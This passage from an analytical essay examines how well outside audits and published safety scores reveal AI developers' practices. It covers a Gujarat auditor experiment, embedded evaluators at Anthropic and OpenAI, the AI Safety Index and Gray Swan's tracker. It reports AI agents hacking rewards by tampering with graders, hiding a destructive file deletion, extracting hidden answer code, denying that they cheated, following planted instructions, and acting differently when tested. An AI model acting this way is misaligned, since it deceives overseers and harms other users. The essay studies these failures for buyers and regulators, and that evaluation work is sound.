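- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The team also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that it might. It found that 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many were only just below it, so they looked plausible and were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

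The new system reduced false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution at these plants was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, or about a fifth of the typical gap between one plant's reading and the average. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

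The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants received them all together. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and her co-authors also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can bribe even an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the measurements, and a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor as long as plants do the choosing, even when somebody checks the work.

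The study persuaded the regulator, which announced in January 2015 that it would assign auditors at random and double-check their work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research.

### What could work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund that pays auditors the same amount whatever they find. Brundage and colleagues already propose that, at level 3, someone other than the audited company should pay. An auditor could still worry about its access to the next model.

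Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and some of them already work closely with one developer or its rivals. With only three qualified auditors, a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Random assignment would still be useful, because a developer could not dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome report and hire a more lenient one.

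The checks on auditors in Gujarat worked because two people could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet by the same method. Nobody has an equally settled measure of a developer's safety. If two auditors disagreed about whether a company's managers listened to its safety team, a third might not know who was right.

Narrower claims are easier to check. A second team could repeat some of the first team's tests on a stored copy of the model, which, unlike factory smoke, would not have changed since the first tests. If it repeated one audit in five, as in Gujarat, and each repeat cost as much as the original, the checks would add 20% to the total cost, or an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per level 1 audit.

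Bonuses for accuracy are riskier, because they would reward auditors only for what somebody else can check. An auditor might put most of its effort into repeatable tests and neglect harder questions, such as whether staff feel free to report problems. A bonus also couldn't reward an accurate estimate of a very rare disaster, since nobody would know the correct answer.

The Gujarat plants had a strong reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. An AI developer will have a similar reason only if a bad audit result leads to consequences such as lost customers, higher insurance premiums or a penalty under a law that requires audits.

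### What outside reviewers saw in 2025 and 2026

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside reviewers had only the access of an ordinary user, which is much less than levels 3 and 4 would require. They describe METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, as one of the first level 1 audits.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model through a programming interface for ten business days and used five tasks to judge how far it might speed up AI research. METR wrote a summary for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. In the summary, METR states that it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or whether the model had particular alignment properties, such as a tendency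 to follow its developer's intentions. A buyer who knew only that METR had evaluated the model might assume that METR had checked much more.

Too little time can limit a review as much as restricted access. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. OpenAI gave them two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results from the investigators' agents were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

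METR's study of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models went much deeper. It lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR saw data on training and computing power and results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The study's length and access resemble level 2, although METR was answering a narrower question than whether Anthropic's safety practices were good.

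METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought, and because an individual's speed can differ from the whole company's.

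The study shows what access to unreleased models can add. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in an earlier system card, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

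The public may see little of an independent audit. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, and list the kinds of evidence removed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

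McCandlish's reason is plausible given the races between developers discussed earlier, but outsiders cannot judge whether each cut was necessary. METR also reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. Another auditor with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and the public cannot tell how different it might have been.

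### How far Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their promises

In September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development, he also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same at his company. These "embedded evaluators" could watch a model being developed, rather than test the finished product for a few days.

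The companies were more cautious when they negotiated the details. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly if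 it does not reveal what was redacted.

For METR, this is close to what Anthropic promised. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at that level while it reviews the part of the August Risk Report about chemical and biological weapons. McCandlish says that METR's study of Anthropic's speed began well before the promise and was separate from it, so the study was not a product of the new programme.

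OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to control them, and whether anyone would notice.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
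- **METR** will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). They cover how the model behaves and how well OpenAI monitors it.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

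These reviewers will see much that customers cannot, including source code, training data and some unreleased models, but they will have less access than an employee. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. If other employees approach Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

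Such limits matter most for the practices that are hardest for buyers to observe. A reviewer can learn from test records that a model deceives people, but may need a private conversation with an employee to learn that a manager ignored the result. An employee is less likely to raise a complaint if OpenAI has to know about the conversation.

OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that reviewers can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also presented the programme as part of its commitments under a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed at the White House in September and that calls for independent outside auditors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may well satisfy that agreement, but not Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He still welcomes the programme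 because OpenAI let these organisations in voluntarily and he considers them credible.

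## What published safety scores measure

Audits of frontier developers are rare, but safety scores are easy to look up. A high score can mean that a company has careful practices, that it has written a good policy, or only that one of its models behaved well in a set of tests. These do not always go together. In July 2026, a panel of experts gave the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud an F for how it assesses risk but a C- for the harm its products do now, partly because its models did better than expected in safety tests. The same panel gave xAI a D for its published safety policy and an F for current harm.

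### How the AI Safety Index works

Those grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), probably the best-known score of company practices. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The Summer 2026 edition of its Index is the fourth, and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
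|---|---:|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities; outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety tests; past incidents; military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether the published policy sets measurable thresholds |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection of whistleblowers |
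| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents; positions on regulation |

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. They used the American scale, on which an A counts as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

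Every domain counts equally towards the total, but each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The four governance indicators together therefore count as much as the ten on information sharing. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each governance indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator 1/60.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. If four experts graded a domain and one changed a company's grade from C to F, the company's domain score would fall by 0.5 and its overall score by 0.08. That drop is larger than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, in fifth and sixth place, but smaller than the gap between any other adjacent companies in the ranking.

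Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33. No company got more than a C+. OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the company is listed as a C in the results table of the institute's report but as a C+ in the text.

### Poor practice or poor disclosure?

Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer because they have more good news to report, as the unraveling argument predicts. But answering can also raise a company's score, because it gives reviewers facts they could not find elsewhere and because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

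xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh. Its silence may have contributed, but reviewers had other reasons to mark it down. They criticised reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including children.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot verify what companies claim, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. When reviewers considered governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F, which a buyer might take to mean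 that the panel had found something bad.

Removing the Information Sharing domain, which rewards openness most directly, is one way to test how much openness affects the ranking. But the institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, and these are apparently rounded down. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66, for example, appears as a C+ (2.3), though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). An average of the letter grades is therefore too low, especially for the weakest companies, because an F can mean anything from 0 to just under 0.7.

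The exact overall scores allow a better estimate. OpenAI's overall score is 2.28, so its six domain scores add up to 6 × 2.28 = 13.68. Its B- for Information Sharing means a score of at least 2.7 and less than 3.0, so the other five domains average between 2.14 and 2.20.

| Company | Published score, six domains | Without Information Sharing: average of letters | Without Information Sharing: range from exact totals |
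|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.40 | 2.45–2.53 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.98 | 2.14–2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.80 | 1.81–1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.78–0.84 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.52–0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.20–0.26 |

Without the Information Sharing domain, the companies rank in the same order, except that Alibaba Cloud may overtake Z.ai. Excluding that domain does not fully remove the effect of openness, because reviewers in the other five domains also relied mainly on what companies had chosen to publish.

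### A campaigning organisation as examiner

The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, said when the previous edition came out that the lack of regulation had put AI companies in a race to the bottom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025).

Some indicators reflect the institute's own positions. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another covers what companies do to influence AI safety laws. A developer could test its models very carefully and still oppose both the statement and a particular law. But these indicators belong to the Information Sharing domain, so the calculation above already removes their direct effect. Also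 removing the Existential Safety domain, which is closest to the institute's main concern, would leave the top four companies in the same order.

The choice of reviewers affects the companies' letter grades more than their ranking. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but several have strong public views. In a comment on the Index's website, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel less worried about future AI could have given several companies a B on the same evidence. Anthropic's lead over Mistral is therefore more informative than its C+.

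Companies have defended themselves mostly by describing their safety work. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI told the newspaper that it invests heavily in safety research and tests its models with independent experts. Google DeepMind said it takes a scientific approach and pointed to its safety framework. Neither statement identified a mistake in the grades.

The grades also go out of date quickly. Reviewers saw no evidence from after 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's score does not reflect its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

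### Ratings of published policies

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risks, rates companies only on their published safety frameworks. It checks whether a framework identifies the risks, sets measurable limits for them, specifies what the company will do when a model reaches a limit, and makes somebody responsible. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It has updated the ratings since, most recently in July 2026.

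The Summer 2026 Index ranks the same companies' frameworks in almost the same order, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. This weakly confirms SaferAI's ratings, because the institute's reviewers gave their own grades but used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a policy of this kind by December 2025. They include Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which the Index does not grade. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published one by the Index's Summer 2026 edition. Rating the policies is a reasonable way to learn what companies have promised, and it can expose serious gaps. The Index's reviewers noticed that OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders override its safety advisory group, and that xAI's does not specify who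 makes the decisions.

However, a company may break its policy or change it. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. A customer who chose one of these companies because of its promise could not enforce it.

### What models refuse to do

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety score on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the score measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first. The score combines five tests, one of which checks whether a model still refuses when the user tries common tricks to get round its safeguards.

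Refusals of harmful requests count for more than answers to harmless ones, and how much more can decide how the models rank. One of the five tests is evidently adapted from FORTRESS, a set of 1,010 requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless version. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues gave models one score for risk and another for refusing harmless requests, both from 0 (best) to 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for refusing harmless requests, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2.

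To combine the two, suppose that we subtract each from 100 and take a weighted average:

| Weight on avoiding harm | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 82.1 | 86.6 |
| 80% | 84.4 | 81.6 |

Claude ranks higher only if avoiding harm makes up more than about 69% of the score. Newer models have replaced both, but any score that combines these two goals requires choosing how to weight them. The schools and chemistry laboratories in the earlier example would want different weights.

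The first version of the Artificial Analysis score covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer, and privacy, where the answer depends heavily on context. It therefore measures resistance to misuse, one of the four meanings of safety described at the start. A model could score very well and still ignore its user's instructions when working on its own.

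Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters the developer has added. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without such filters. This is a fair way to compare what a criminal could get each model to do, since a criminal running an open-weight model would not add filters. But the score may understate the safety of an open-weight model that a bank runs behind good filters.

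The company worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to develop a list of AI risks to accompany the score, and 24 other named organisations supported the work. Some of these organisations, including AI21 and Reflection, build models themselves, so they had a chance to influence which risks the score covers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not among the named partners.

### What agents do on their own

Also on 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests. One of them measures reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without properly doing it, for example by tampering with the program that grades the work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still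 using and did not report this.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Repeating a scenario shows whether a model behaves consistently, but it reveals little about what the model would do in other situations. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a model will encounter, a model that behaved perfectly in all 25 could still cheat in as many as 11% of those situations, at 95% confidence. The choice of scenarios might explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but it can't explain the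 gap between 4% and 60%.

Other tests had more worrying results for some of the same companies. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. These results may be consistent with Gray Swan's low figures, which come from different tasks and partly from newer models. Results also depend on whether a tester counts how often a model cheats or whether it ever does. A model that cheats in 0.8% of attempts has a 91% chance of cheating at least once in 300 attempts.

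Gray Swan also tested whether models follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. This is a serious risk for an agent that reads a company's email, because anyone can send it a message. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

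InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out that two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the worst results for reward hacking. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, but the title of Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) oversimplifies in saying that open models fared worst.

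Gray Swan is independent in that it does not build frontier models, but it has customers who do. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises pre-release testing to developers and safety training to those who build open-weight models. The company could gain business from an alarming result for an open-weight model, and lose some by embarrassing a large developer. Nvidia, which developed 12 of the 17 tests with Gray Swan, has its own models in the comparison. The 94.3% for its Nemotron model suggests that Nvidia did not get favourable treatment on at least that test.

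### When the rankings disagree

For four companies, the Index's grades can be set beside the results for reward hacking:

| Company | Index: overall | Index: Safety Frameworks | Index: Current Harms | Gray Swan: rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
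| xAI | F | D | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic and OpenAI do relatively well on everything, and xAI does badly on nearly everything. Google's overall grade is close to OpenAI's, but one Google model cheated nearly 80 times as often as OpenAI's best.

Both results could be right. The Index grades a company on its policies, its organisation and its models, mainly the flagship ones, while Gray Swan's figure is for one model from a line that Google sells as fast and cheap. Google's more powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, did very well against planted instructions. A company's overall grade is therefore a poor guide to any one of its models, as is one test of a model to its results on other tests. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) also found that safety scores differed significantly between models and between types of harm.

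A buyer can make some use of the disagreement by looking at the scores that match their concern. For a model that will read incoming email, resistance to planted instructions should matter much more than the company's whistleblowing policy. A buyer who wants to know whether the developer would delay a dangerous release would learn almost nothing from Gray Swan's tests, and more from the Index's grades for governance and frameworks.

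Rankings that agree may not be independent. Gray Swan's tests cover the same five broad areas of risk as the list that Artificial Analysis drew up with Nvidia and with Gray Swan's support. If the list omits an important risk, both scores may miss it.

### Safety or general capability?

A model may also get a better safety score simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, examined this across dozens of models. It combined each model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely scores on each safety test tracked capability.

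"Safetywashing" compares AI models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. Some scores tracked capability very closely, including those on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and a test of whether they can recognise unethical behaviour. Others, such as scores on tests of social bias, did not. On tests of knowledge that could help to make weapons, more capable models were more dangerous because they knew more. The paper's title refers to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

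A safety test can be useful even if its scores closely track capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more reliable for its users, whatever the reason. But its better score is not evidence that the developer spent more on safety, because the score would probably have risen anyway as the model became more capable. A buyer who wants to reward careful developers needs tests that a model cannot pass through capability alone.

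More recent tests suggest that some kinds of safety do not come automatically with capability. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a test in which an agent's safe method keeps failing while a harmful shortcut would work. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models at the time, took the harmful option 79% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B did so 75.2% of the time. One pair of models does not establish a general pattern. Gray Swan's results are also ambiguous. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both recent models from leading developers, cheated very often, but the models that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also build some of the most capable models. Artificial Analysis charts its safety score against its measure of general intelligence, so readers can see how closely those two measures are related.

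Old safety tests reveal little about how models differ if nearly every model passes them. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced a common set of safety tests when developers mostly used their own, which made models hard to compare. The AI Safety Index still uses it as one of the indicators of current harm. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* lists one of HELM Safety's components as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. The original version of that component used 16 attack methods to disguise harmful requests, while HELM Safety makes the requests directly, so passing shows only that a model refuses undisguised requests.

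Safety scores can depend as much on a test's wording as on its difficulty. PropensityBench gave some harmful tools innocent names, such as "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data", while still telling the models what the tools would do. With the innocent names, the misuse rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 12.2% to 47.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of these models' apparent caution was a reaction to dangerous-sounding words.

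## How safety scores are gamed

Gaming a safety score means raising it without making the model safer. For example, if a model reacts mainly to dangerous-sounding words, its developer can raise the next version's test score by training it to refuse whenever those words appear.

Suppose a model's score on a refusal test rises from 70 to 76. The developer may have made the model safer, or it may have been lucky with the questions, which is measurement error and lowers scores as often as it raises them. The developer may also have lied about the result, which is fraud, or run the test several times and published only the best result, which is gaming even though the published number is true. A reader who sees only the 76 cannot tell which of these happened. Repeating the test with new questions helps, because a real improvement should appear again, unlike a lucky score.

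### How a score can draw effort away from safety

A score can also make a product less safe even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If the employer pays for results on the measured tasks, the workers neglect the others. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

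Suppose that a developer's safety team has 100 hours. It can spend them on making the model refuse harmful requests, which a public score measures, or on searching for dangers that nobody has thought of, which no score measures. Each task adds points of safety equal to the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours are the most useful. Without a score, the developer values both kinds of point equally, and the team splits its time evenly. Once there is a score, points for refusals also attract customers, so the developer values them more:

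| Value of a refusal point to the developer | Hours on refusals | Hours on the search | Safety that the score measures | Total safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as a search point (no score) | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Twice a search point | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Four times a search point | 94 | 6 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Only refusal points matter | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The measured part of safety is 41% higher in the last row than in the first, but total safety is 29% lower. The developer might also give the team more time because of the score. If the team spent all its time on refusals, it would need 200 hours to make the model as safe as it was without a score.

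Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for time, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. In the example, a weak reward does little harm, since doubling the value of refusals lowers total safety by 5%.

The argument assumes that people will do some unmeasured work without a reward. In the earlier example of hidden safety spending, a developer that cared only about profit cut everything buyers could not see. Such a developer has no unmeasured work left to neglect, so a score for refusals can only make its model safer. A score is most likely to reduce safety at developers that were already doing more than buyers could observe.

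Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A developer could give the search for unknown dangers to a separate team with a fixed budget, so nobody on that team gains by working on refusals instead. But the company's managers would still set the budget and want a good score.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all equally safe. Their scores vary by luck around an average of 70, with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores follow the usual bell curve and are independent of one another, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

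70 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 77.7

A developer can publish a score of about 78 for a model whose true level is 70 by testing several versions and reporting only the best result. The expected best score is 74.2 with three versions and 80 with 27. If someone retests the winning version with new questions, its expected score is 70.

Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores are correlated. The expected gain must therefore be multiplied by √(1 − correlation), which makes it smaller. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation between related versions of Qwen, an open-weight model, on two capability tests. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as a random sample, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in one of the tests that way. At those correlations, the expected best score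 among ten versions would be 75.7 and 72.2, respectively.

Ordinary measurement error is often a bigger problem than hidden versions. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next one down on a public leaderboard. For 391 claims, the gap was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. Another claim was convincing on that assumption but would not be if the developer had secretly tried three or more versions.

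### The Chatbot Arena case

The best-documented case of developers choosing among many versions comes from a ranking of popularity, not safety. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then took second place with the one it made public.

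Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to see how much luck affected the scores. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the gap between the identical copies was within the normal margin of error. This is true, but a developer that picks the best of many scores benefits from that kind of error.

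The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena objected that the first depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. LMArena estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The margin of error for the identical copies was roughly 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 equally good models would then score about 20 points too high, though more votes would reduce the error.

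Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a developer whose models appear on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test, for example to three at a time. LMArena did neither, but it changed how it presents scores. It had previously published a score after 2,000 votes, including votes from before the model's release. By September 2025, its *Leaderboard Policy* required a "preliminary" label on the score of any anonymously tested model until enough people had voted after its release. As new votes arrive, the votes that made a lucky version look good count for less.

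By April 2026, the site, now called Arena, also required developers who wanted a model ranked before its full public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models would be identical. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. Developers can still test many versions and see the results privately.

New votes remove the benefit of luck, but a developer that has tested 27 versions has also learned what kind of answer voters like. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. That is a reasonable defence for a popularity ranking, but on a safety test the same practice could favour a version that is good at the test but no safer in other situations.

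### Choosing how to count

Developers can also choose which test to publish, which settings to use and how to count awkward results. METR (2026) showed how much the counting can matter when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

The model cheated on some of the tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had from any other public model it had tested with the same software. It calculated the result in three ways:

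| How METR counted the attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Estimate is beyond the tasks' reliable range |

An attempt that involves cheating can be counted as a failure because the model has not done what the task asked, or as a success because the model might have been able to do the task honestly and finding the hidden answer is itself a sign of ability. Excluding these attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

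METR published all three estimates, so it was not gaming the result. But a developer that could quote just one would have a wide range to choose from, and its choice might depend on the audience. A long time horizon helps sell a model to programmers, while a short one is more reassuring to a regulator worried about AI systems that can do AI research without people.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it relied partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. METR also thinks a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats, so a developer's choice of settings might change the result. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

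### Training towards a known test

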